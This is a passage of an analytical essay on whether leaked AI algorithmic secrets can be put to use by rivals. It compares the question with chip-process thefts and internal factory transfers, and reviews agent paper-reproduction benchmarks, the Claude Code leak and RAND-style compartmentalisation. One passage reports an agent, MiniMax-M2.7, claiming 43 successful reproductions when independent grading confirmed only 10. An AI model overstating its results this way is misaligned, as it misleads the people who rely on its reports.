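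There is stronger evidence that documents and people worked in combination. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology to skip years* (2026) reports Jeon's testimony that CXMT used the technology to avoid years of research and development. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that in September 2026 a former Samsung manager appealing a conviction admitted wrongdoing for the first time and told the court that CXMT's process was Samsung's.

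Defendants have reasons to tell a court what it wants to hear. Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) reports that the appeals court took Kim's cooperation with the authorities into account when it cut Kim's sentence in 2025. But testimony that a competitor built its process on the stolen material makes the offence look more serious, so it isn't obviously self-serving. The judges at Kim's retrial also concluded that Kim had used Samsung's secrets in China, which goes further than finding that the secrets had left Korea.

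CXMT's share of the world DRAM market is a less useful measure of what the leak achieved. 유 puts it at about 5 percent, while Tom's Hardware puts it at 10 percent. The share also depends on how many factories CXMT could afford to build, what it charged and how much memory its customers wanted. Without the leak, CXMT might have reached the same share a few years later, or not at all.

Stolen know-how can be worth buying even if a competitor still has to work out most of the process for itself. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison for selling chipmaking trade* puts the payment for Jeon's information at $2 million. If that information had saved CXMT 1 percent of what Samsung spent on development, it would have been worth about $12 million, six times the price.

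## How much of an AI method can be written down

CXMT needed factories and machines before it could use Samsung's 620-step recipe. An AI method is largely software, so a thief who copies the right files may get working parts as well as a description of them. How much that helps depends on what the files contain and what they need in order to run.

### Three kinds of insight

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group algorithmic insights, the know-how that improves AI systems, by when developers use them:

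- **Training insights** improve the basic model. They include designs such as the transformer, on which most language models rely, methods of cleaning data, and *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing and data.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model after that first stage, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind they prefer.
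- **Inference insights** make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. Developers can store the weights less precisely to save memory, or prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

Their definition excludes the weights, raw data, and general knowledge that is already public. A rival could therefore steal every insight a company has and still lack the company's training data.

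Insights vary enormously in size. Some are tuning tricks that a researcher could explain in a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code. Gradient clipping, a long-published technique on RAND's list, is one of the small ones. At each step of training, the computer calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers that determines how much to change each weight. Now and then a gradient comes out enormous, and the resulting change damages the model. Clipping sets a maximum length, *c*, and shrinks any longer gradient, *g*, to fit:

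if |g| > c, replace g with c × g / |g|

Suppose the limit on a gradient's length is 1 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Clipping changes it to (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a length of 1. A programmer with a working training program can add this in a line or two. A full training pipeline has to feed text to thousands of chips, divide the model among them, save its progress and recover when a chip fails. Nobody could explain all of that in one conversation, but someone with access to the files could copy it.

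The same insight often exists in several forms, and each may contain something the others lack. The code for a training recipe has to include every setting but may not explain them, and an internal report that does may omit half the settings. Outsiders can also learn some insights without a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once one company released such a model, its competitors knew the idea worked but still had to find out how to do it.

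### A few lines of code or tribal knowledge

In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (transcribed in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government for more help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress how easily secrets could get out.

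The figure is still plausible. If a company spends $1 billion on training, a short code change that achieves the same result with 10 percent less computing saves $100 million. Such improvements also add up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing for the same result.

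The most valuable insights are not necessarily the largest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong relationship between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop thought that even the transformer's attention mechanism, which weighs how relevant each word in a passage is to the others, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. That is plausible because the formula for attention fits on one line, but it was the judgement of a small group of experts rather than a measurement.

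In Situational Awareness, an essay series on AI and national security, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that several people at trading firms told him they could wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. He thinks many key AI secrets could also be passed on in a short conversation. But he estimates that only dozens of people at an AI company need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, while more need the basic idea. Someone who has overheard the idea may therefore still have a lot of work to do.

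Others in the industry think the important knowledge is hard to copy. In June 2025, while Meta was trying to hire leading AI researchers, the Wall Street Journal reported that a handful of them had built up what one called "tribal knowledge". The passage, which Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reproduces, describes this knowledge as almost impossible to replicate. The researcher is anonymous, and only the words "tribal knowledge" are certainly the researcher's own. Researchers also have a financial interest in seeming irreplaceable.

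A better argument for this view is that a finished method doesn't show how it was chosen. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and *ablation* experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a method to find out what it contributes. Analysts they cite put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The people who ran the earlier experiments know which alternatives failed and which settings are delicate. A published paper usually omits most of that, but a company's internal records may include it, so those records, if leaked, could be more useful than the final code.

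Amodei's description of training gives this view some support. He told CFR that developers grow their models more than they build them, and that making the models reliable is very difficult. A company in that position has some causal ambiguity about its methods, meaning it doesn't fully know why they work, much like the Moscow physicists with their silk thread.

The two views are compatible, because two lines of code may save $100 million for a company that already has the other 50,000 lines and be useless to one that doesn't.

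### Training runs and fabs

Software largely avoids the kind of typing error that spoiled one of Intel's transfers, because a computer can copy a file exactly and quickly check that the two versions match. If a method has 500 settings in one file, copying the file reproduces them all.

A copied program can also perform almost exactly like the original. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) used programs from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. When Zhao and colleagues ran the record-holding programs on their own computers, they got nearly the same times. The competition specifies the hardware, a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the training data is public, so they had matched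 the equipment and materials about as closely as Intel would have.

Copying is harder when the hardware is different. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (language models that can write and run code by themselves) try to reproduce published machine-learning papers on a university cluster. One agent failed to install the necessary software for eight papers whose authors had released everything, in five cases because some packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's type of processor. Another agent met the same problem and, in one case, solved it by rebuilding the package from its source code. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper, so written accounts can differ from actual practice in AI as well as in factories.

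Differences in data may be harder to notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional AI company with a training recipe that saves a lot of computing, but how much it saves depends on the mix of training data. A researcher on the data team has to ask the training team how the mix affects the savings. A rival that stole only the recipe could follow it perfectly with different data and never learn why it saved less than expected.

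A failed small-scale attempt costs very little. Salunkhe and colleagues price an hour on one H100 chip at $2, so a three-minute run on eight chips costs about 80 cents. Chip engineers can test a process on a few wafers, but they need a working fab to do it. AI developers lose this advantage at full scale. Amodei spoke of training costs rising from $100 million towards $10 billion, and few companies could afford many failures at those prices.

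Cheap, quick runs also make faults easier to find. The southern bakery, at one test a day, could never have tried every combination of the 20 differences that might have been spoiling its bread. If each test were a three-minute training run, a thousand machines could try them all in a little over two days, for about $840,000. If the engineers assumed that at most two differences interacted, they could test all 190 pairs on one machine in less than ten hours. An AI company can therefore sometimes make up for a missing explanation by testing many combinations, provided that the fault shows up in a small run.

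Small runs can be remarkably good at predicting large ones. Amodei says that he and colleagues at OpenAI measured trends in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trends would continue up to $10 billion. A simple scaling law has the form

L = a × C^(−b)

where *L* is the model's error, *C* is the computing used to train it, and *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers estimate from small runs. Each tenfold increase in computing then cuts the error by the same proportion. If the error is 4.0 for a $1,000 model and 3.6 for a $10,000 model, a fall of 10 percent, the law predicts an error of about 2.1 for a $1 billion model.

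That forecast assumes that the method stays the same, but a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Some tricks work at both sizes. Speedrun competitors invented a training technique called Muon on a model with only 124 million weights, and researchers later found that it helped much larger ones. But some problems, such as faults in coordinating thousands of chips, can't appear on a machine with eight. For small experiments, copying an AI method is much easier than copying a fab. The largest training runs are more like fabs, because each attempt is expensive and some faults appear only when everything is running together.

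### Following written hints

Zhao and colleagues also used the speedrun to test how well agents could follow written instructions. In each of 19 tasks, an agent started with one record-holding program and had to match the next record. It received no other help, or one or more of three hints about what the next record-holder had changed. The hints were an outline of the new code (known as pseudocode), a description in ordinary prose, and a short imitation of a research paper. Zhao and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of the improvement it recovered:

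share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent manages 9, it has recovered half the improvement.

This comparison keeps the agent, the machine and the starting program the same and changes only the documents, which Intel and TSMC never did. On average, agents based on four leading models of the time recovered less than 20 percent of the improvement without hints. The best of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40 percent with pseudocode and 46 percent, its highest score, with all three hints. With the documents, the agents recovered more than twice as much as without them, but still less than half of an improvement that somebody had already made and described.

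The kind of document made a large difference. With only the prose description or the imitation paper, o3-mini recovered 12 to 26 percent, depending on how it searched for solutions. Pseudocode leaves the reader fewer decisions because it is closer to the finished program.

Extra documents sometimes made the agents perform worse. Agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because they attempted complicated changes and broke the program. One record used a software tool that was probably too new for the models to have learned about in training. When Zhao and colleagues supplied an article explaining the tool, with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10 percent to 6 percent. The agents had the information but couldn't use it, probably because they lacked absorptive capacity.

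In another test, o3-mini recovered about 60 percent of one early improvement when it started from the real program from the previous record, but only about 20 percent when it started from its own imperfect copy of that program. In the second case, it recovered none of the next improvement. A rival that rebuilds a series of methods from documents, without a working program, could accumulate errors in the same way.

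These scores are out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 experiment by Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. Those agents were searching for improvements rather than following hints, and they could have learned from earlier records. Even so, in about a year agents went from struggling to repeat known improvements to beating a human baseline.

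### Rebuilding whole papers

A hint about one change to a working program is much easier to use than a paper about a whole method. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) explains that an agent gets only the paper, and has to write the code and run the experiments. Agents can earn partial credit under detailed marking schemes that the papers' authors helped to write. The best agent in OpenAI's original tests scored 21 percent.

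LLM Stats' *PaperBench* now lists a score of 63.5 percent for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It doesn't show which version of the test was used. An easier version grades the code without checking the results, so this score may not be comparable with scores from the full test.

Salunkhe and colleagues provide newer and more demanding evidence. They chose 100 papers from a leading 2025 conference and picked one central result from each, such as an accuracy of 79.42 percent at classifying satellite images. An agent had to get that result, within a set tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself. It could use the paper and whatever the authors had released:

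| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code, though the data was public | Write the program from the paper | 15% |

The pattern suggests that code helps much more than prose, but the rows cover different papers, and authors who release everything may also write clearer papers or use simpler methods. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 14 of 34 papers in the top row and 4 of 33 in the bottom row. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the top two rows could be.

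The best agent failed on more than half of the papers even when it had the code, data and weights. Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that this material was available, but no human had tried the experiments on the same cluster. In 76 of the 400 total attempts, an agent followed the right procedure but got a number outside the tolerance. Some of those misses may be due to chance, different hardware or an error in the original paper.

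Experts can often rebuild a method from its description, so the agents' failures don't show that the papers contained too little information. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 percent) without using the authors' code. Those papers were older and judged by different standards, so the 64 percent isn't directly comparable with the 15 percent.

A larger but looser test took place in the summer of 2026. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from a major conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the 2,226 papers participants examined, and counted 266 papers, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Many attempts were small in scale or lacked some of the authors'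 files, so a determined and well-funded rival could probably reproduce well over 12 percent.

### What agents add to a document

In Szulanski's 1996 survey, a recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight of any barrier. If agents can supply some of that capacity, a rival needs fewer experienced engineers to use leaked documents. An agent can explain an unfamiliar term, install software and write code from a description. The untrained workers at Tangshan would have needed a Soviet expert for this kind of help.

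Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents could do without a document to follow. They took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. They dismissed promising ideas after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets, kept going with unpromising ones, and left more than half of the money unspent. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. These graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading, which may have influenced the grades, but an agent running a different company's model failed in much the same way.

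A leaked document could supply much of what these agents lacked. They would learn from it which idea worked, so they wouldn't need the judgement to choose it, and their engineering might be good enough to implement it. Theft could therefore become more useful as agents improve, at least until they can find the same ideas themselves.

The agents' weaknesses would still matter wherever the document left something out. In 63 of the 400 attempts to reproduce papers, an agent wrote the program but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used, on average, only 29 percent of the computing available. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they first checked that part against a figure in the paper. A leak that included the source's own results, such as the model's error at each stage of training, would give a rival's agents more figures to check against.

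People would also need to supervise the agents' work. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the independent grading confirmed only 10. A company that believed such claims might put a faulty method into a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

All these tests probably understate what the best agents can do now. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from old tests of research agents, and notes that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17 percent in October 2024 to 64 percent in February 2026. It also cites a finding that the length of software and research tasks agents can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in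 September 2026, early testers at the newsletter Latent Space described it as one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. This was an impression from practical work, not a controlled test, but the testers were using a much newer model than those behind most of the published scores.

But a thief might not want to use the strongest agents. Many run only on their developers' computers, so the thief would have to send the documents to another AI company, possibly the one they were stolen from. Three of the four agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested use models that anyone can download and run privately, so their scores are more relevant to a secretive thief than they first appear.

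Even a very capable agent doesn't know what the source left unwritten. It can draw on the public literature and find some missing details by running thousands of cheap experiments. But when a detail matters only in the largest training runs, each experiment would cost too much. For a rival with good agents, those details are likely to be the hardest part of a leaked method to replace, unless the source wrote them down.

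## From willing transfers to leaked AI documents

The evidence from factories and shops suggests a simple argument about AI leaks:

1. Transfers between willing units of one company often struggle, even when the practice is fully documented.
2. A rival with leaked material has fewer documents than a sister unit would have, and no help from the source.
3. So the rival should struggle more than the sister unit.

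Even a very difficult transfer can leave the recipient much better off, so difficulty alone does not show that leaks do little harm.

### Do documented transfers struggle?

Firms often struggle to transfer documented know-how internally, though the research doesn't establish how often. Szulanski's 1996 survey was designed to favour difficult transfers, and some of the practices it covered may have lacked good manuals.

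Chipmakers document their processes far more thoroughly, and their transfers went better. Yields at Intel's later fabs and TSMC's first Arizona fab roughly matched those at the original fabs. But both companies also had experienced engineers available and an original fab still running. The Chinese steel plants that lost their Soviet teachers support the premise more strongly, because their new machines added almost nothing to their output for two years.

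The premise that firms struggle to transfer documented know-how is reasonable if "struggle" means that transfers are often slow and costly, but not if it means that they usually fail. In Teece's projects, transferring the know-how made up about a fifth of the total cost on average, which is expensive but probably much cheaper than inventing the technology again.

### What a leak contains

A rival with a leak has, almost by definition, no help from the source, but thieves can often reach people as well as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, including bribery, planting a job candidate and drawing out employees in conversation. The experts at their workshop consistently rated approaches that work through people as the most serious threat. If a rival hires someone who has used the method, as CXMT did with Samsung's process, the case looks more like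 an unauthorized transfer than a leak.

Whether the rival has fewer documents depends on what leaked. A few forum messages contain much less than a training manual, but a complete internal archive could contain more, such as failed experiments and frank complaints that nobody would put in a manual for a sister site. The thief also doesn't have to follow the source's security rules, such as the ones that stopped TSMC's recruits from using Google's translation service.

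Leaked material also goes out of date, whereas a sister factory at Intel would have received every change as it happened. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of 11 coding agents. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the newest source code they could get was a snapshot leaked in March 2026, although Anthropic was selling a later version by July. They first studied eight of the agents in April, and when they checked newer versions three months later, they had to substantially revise three of their general observations.

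### How a leak changes each barrier

The claim that a rival should struggle more holds only if everything else is equal, and a rival laboratory differs from a sister factory in other ways too. A leak makes some of the nine barriers in Szulanski's survey worse and others better:

| Barrier | Likely effect of a leak | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | Better for a leading laboratory, worse for a newcomer | A competitor may already train similar models |
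| Causal ambiguity | Worse | The rival can't question the source or watch it work |
| Arduous relationship | As bad as possible | The two sides have no contact |
| Recipient lacks motivation | Better | The rival wanted the material |
| Barren organisational context | Worse | The rival may have to hide the material from most of its own staff |
| Unproven knowledge | Better | The source's product shows that something in the method works |
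| Source seems unreliable | Mixed | The source has visible results but may have planted false documents |
| Source lacks motivation | As bad as possible | The source wants the copy to fail |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | Little change | This depends on the rival's own habits |

Adding up the survey's weights would not show whether a leak is harder overall, because every source in the survey gave some help.

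Absorptive capacity had the largest weight, and it probably varies the most among rivals. Unlike the new graduates TSMC trained in Tainan, researchers at a leading AI company have spent years on the same problems as the people whose messages they are reading, so they may be missing only one idea.

Recipients also need resources besides skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Suppose a recipe halves the computing needed to train a model, and the source uses it to train one in three months. With the stolen recipe, a laboratory with half the source's chips could train a model of the same quality in six months instead of 12. A laboratory with 1 percent of the source's chips would need 25 years instead of 50. Only the first laboratory could realistically train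 the model, though the second could still sell the recipe to somebody with more chips or use part of it to fix a particular weakness.

Strong motivation can also hinder a transfer, as it did during ramp-up for the eager recipients Szulanski studied. AI researchers are hired to develop their own ideas, so a team that receives a competitor's recipe may try to improve it before getting the original to work.

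### A rival doesn't have to match the original

Companies judge an internal transfer against the original. If the southern bakery copies the northern method and its waste falls from 8 loaves in 100 to 6, head office will be disappointed, because the northern bakery wastes only 2. But if a competing bakery steals the manual and gets the same result, the theft has succeeded, because the competitor has cut its waste by a quarter without paying for any research.

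This difference weakens the inference that a leak does little harm because the rival will struggle to use it. The survey measured difficulty partly by unmet expectations, and a thief may expect much less than a head office does. Suppose a laboratory's method cuts computing costs by 20 percent, and a rival that spends $500 million on training gets only a quarter of that benefit. The rival still saves 5 percent, or $25 million.

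Partial copying works only if the parts of the method are useful separately. A rival can adopt a gradient clipping method from a leaked document and ignore the rest. A training recipe that depends on a particular mix of data is more like a chip manufacturing process, in which using the correct settings for only half of the steps may not produce a working chip.

A successful method can also be reused. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a stolen model, which a thief can use immediately, with a stolen technique, which can improve every model the thief later trains. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would not have obtained a model, but could have made every language model they trained much more useful.

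### A model in months

A simple model helps to show when a leak saves time. Suppose a laboratory that works independently needs *S* months to search for a method that works and *E* months to put it into practice. A leak removes 90 percent of the search, because the documents describe the answer. But it makes implementation take half as long again, because the rival has missed what it would have learned by searching, such as which settings are delicate. The two routes then take

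independent work = S + E

with a leak = 0.1S + 1.5E

These percentages are invented. The results for three kinds of method are:

| Search (months) | Implementation (months) | Independent work | With a leak | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 18.3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

When the search takes 12 months and implementation takes four, as it might for an idea that is hard to find but easy to use, the leak cuts the total time by more than half. When the search takes three months and implementation takes 12, the rival gains nothing from the leak. A rival that realised this would put the documents aside and finish in 15 months, while one that didn't would finish more than three months later.

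In general, the leak saves time if 0.9S is greater than 0.5E, so the search must take more than about 56 percent as long as the implementation. A rival may not know in advance whether a stolen method meets this condition, since the documents may not record how long the source spent on each part.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that a leak slows implementation. With a 12-month search and four months of implementation, the leak would still save time unless implementation took 3.7 times as long as usual. With a three-month search and 12 months of implementation, the leak stops saving time once implementation takes about 23 percent longer. If the leak included working code that halved the implementation time, the same rival would finish in 6.3 months instead of 15. Whether the rival has code or only a description therefore matters a great deal for methods that are hard to implement.

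AI agents could also change how much time a leak saves. In the tests described earlier, agents were much better at engineering than at choosing which research ideas to pursue. If agents cut the 12 months of implementation to three and left the search unchanged, the second row of the table would become the third, and a leak that had been useless would save 1.2 months. If agents became equally good at research, they would shorten the search as well, leaving less time for a leak to save.

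The model assumes that the rival would eventually find the method by itself, but the rival might never find it. The model also treats search and implementation as separate, although researchers usually go back and forth between them.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Few AI leaks are public, and none comes with a measurement of how much time it saved anyone. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the breach, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its AI. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.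 Fortune (2024) repeated the Times's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Nobody has reported that a rival used the material, but this is only weak evidence that the breach was harmless. A company that benefited from stolen messages would want to hide it, and OpenAI kept the breach from the public for more than a year.

Messages of this kind would probably save a rival more time in finding promising ideas than in implementing them. Researchers discussing their latest work are likely to mention which ideas are promising, but they have little reason to include every setting. If so, the breach would have been most valuable to a laboratory that could do the engineering itself.

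### The leak of Claude Code

The Claude Code leak was far more complete. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's *harness*, the software around a coding agent's language model that gives the model tools, manages its memory and limits what it can do. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leak did not include the Claude models' weights. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error.

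Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a debugging file in a routine update pointed to an archive of the code, and that developers copied the archive across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. A community project called Claw Code soon rebuilt the harness's design in two other programming languages. Its developers call it a "clean-room" version, meaning they wrote new code instead of copying Anthropic's. According to Barbaste and colleagues, about 100,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project within days. Bookmarks measure interest rather than quality, but the project shows that outsiders could quickly start building from the leaked design.

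It is harder to say what Anthropic's competitors gained. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used the same names as Claude Code for its *hooks*, the points at which users can make the agent run their own commands. Codex could also import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. A leak could explain this, but OpenAI had other ways to get the information, because users have to know the names of hooks to use them, and Claude Code stores its sessions and settings on the user's own computer. Anthropic had also published a series of articles on designing agents, and Barbaste and colleagues leave open how much those articles influenced other companies.

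Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, according to Axios, which considers the product roadmap the new information. The leaked code contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic seemed to have finished but not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. A roadmap mostly saves competitors time by showing them what Anthropic thinks is worth building. They still have to build it, though in this case they could also see how Anthropic had done so.

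On the day of the leak, Axios judged that it gave every competitor a free engineering education, but that education may not have been very valuable. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, scored at least 74 percent on a standard programming test, compared with 72.7 percent for Claude Code. The developers reported these scores themselves and used different models, so the scores don't show that the small harness is better. They do suggest that much of a coding agent's ability comes from the model, which Anthropic did not leak. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in commercial harnesses deals with safety, ease of use and similar matters. Customers still care about these, and a competitor could have learned something about them from the leak.

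This was also the second such leak. The first was in February 2025, when Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of an early version of Claude Code, which it later took down. Thirteen months later, Nolan described Claude Code as perhaps Anthropic's most popular product. The first leak evidently didn't ruin the product, although nobody can tell whether competitors would have been further behind without the leak.

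### From o1 to R1

One of the fastest known cases of imitation apparently needed no leak. OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) uses the case to argue that researchers can replicate a breakthrough with little information about how it works.

Knowing that a method works can save a lot of searching. Before o1, a laboratory had to divide its effort among many ideas that might all fail. If its first three attempts at a reasoning model had gone badly, it would have been sensible to try something else. After o1, it would have had good reason to make a fourth attempt, because it knew a solution existed. In the model above, this knowledge reduces S even without any documents.

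Knowing that a result is possible isn't always enough to reproduce it, as physicists found when they tried to match the sapphire measurements made in Moscow. Some of them may have doubted the reports, whereas anyone who paid for o1 could see what it did. AI researchers could also run many experiments in the time it took the Glasgow group to grease a thread and pump out a vacuum chamber.

The main complication is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models, but do not say that o1 was one of those models. If DeepSeek did train on o1's outputs, it had examples of what it was trying to produce as well as the knowledge that it was possible. R1 would then be much weaker evidence of what a laboratory can do with the idea alone. DeepSeek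 may also have been working on reasoning before OpenAI showed o1, in which case the work took longer than the few months between the two releases.

Whichever explanation is right, a leak of OpenAI's documents after o1 was public could have saved DeepSeek at most about four months, if that is how long it needed without them. A leak a year before the preview could have given it a much longer head start.

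### Which methods stickiness protects

Difficulty of transfer protects a method best when implementing it takes much longer than discovering it. Such methods tend to have many interdependent parts, rely on the source's own data or machines, and cause trouble only in large training runs. A short idea that took years to discover gets little protection. Short ideas are also the easiest to steal, so difficulty of transfer helps a company least where it most needs protection.

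Even good protection weakens over time. Some faults appear only in training runs of a certain size, so a rival with less computing power can't look for them yet. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used for the most advanced models has been growing about fivefold each year. A rival with a fifth of the source's computing power, growing at the same rate, will reach the size of the source's current runs in about a year. It can then find the faults itself, though the source will have moved on to larger runs with new faults.

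A leak's value also falls as other people make the same discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others could remain valuable for years. In the model's first case, a rival with a leak takes 7.2 months to get a method working. If another company publishes the method with good code after six months, a rival that waited might be almost as far along as the one with the leak.

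This makes timing important. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, note that companies keep major models inside the firm for months before release. They argue that a country that wants to lead rather than follow closely would have to steal models during that period. Their argument applies at least as well to documents, because a leaked message may be competitors' only clue to which ideas work until the product is on sale and they can study it.

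Companies therefore have more to lose from leaks about unreleased work, especially when the idea can be explained briefly, but they may not be protecting that work accordingly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for model weights. They also list how to limit the spread of a leaked secret as an open question. Developers copied Claude Code quickly, which suggests that there may be very little anyone can do.

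### Why RAND stresses compartments

A company can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers, but it can't confine a method this way because researchers need to read about it, discuss it and use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend *compartmentalisation*, dividing sensitive knowledge into separate areas and giving each person access only to what they need.

They illustrate this with the fictional company mentioned earlier, whose data researcher has a question about a secret training recipe. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Their five security levels, designed for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable governments, give the researcher progressively less:

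| Security level | What the data researcher receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | The full recipe, in a secure system that any employee can use |
| 2 | A summary from the head of the training team |
| 3 | A summary without the techniques, sent through a monitored channel |
| 4 | A similar summary that two people have approved and marked, so that the company can trace a leak |
| 5 | A similar summary, carried by hand from a separate building |

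Splitting a method among compartments reduces the number of people who know all of it and makes any single theft less complete. Suppose a thief has a 20 percent chance of getting into any one compartment, and therefore of stealing a whole method kept in one. If the company splits the method among three compartments and the thief's chances are independent, the chance of getting all three parts is 0.2^3, or 0.8 percent. The chances won't be independent if one stolen password opens every compartment, so the fourth level gives each compartment its own encryption keys.

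Splitting a method also takes advantage of any stickiness it has. If its parts depend on each other, a thief with one of the three may get much less than a third of the benefit. But a two-line trick is too small to split usefully, so compartments can only limit how many people know it.

But compartments also create the barriers that make transfers inside a company hard. The company deliberately creates an arduous relationship at the fifth level, where the data researcher can't ask the training team a question because she doesn't know who is on it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that companies need compartments, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity.

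The model in months gives a rough way to think about that disagreement. Suppose strict compartments make every project take 10 percent longer and reduce the chance of a damaging leak by 20 percentage points. For the method with a 12-month search and four months of implementation, a leak would save a rival 8.8 months, so the compartments prevent an average loss of about 1.8 months of the company's lead. They also delay the company's own work by 1.6 months, so they are barely worthwhile. For the method with a three-month search and 12 months of implementation, they delay the work by 1.5 months and prevent no loss, because the leak wouldn't have helped the rival. On these invented figures, applying strict compartments to every method would slow the company down for little benefit, and it would do better to reserve them for ideas that are hard to find and easy to use.
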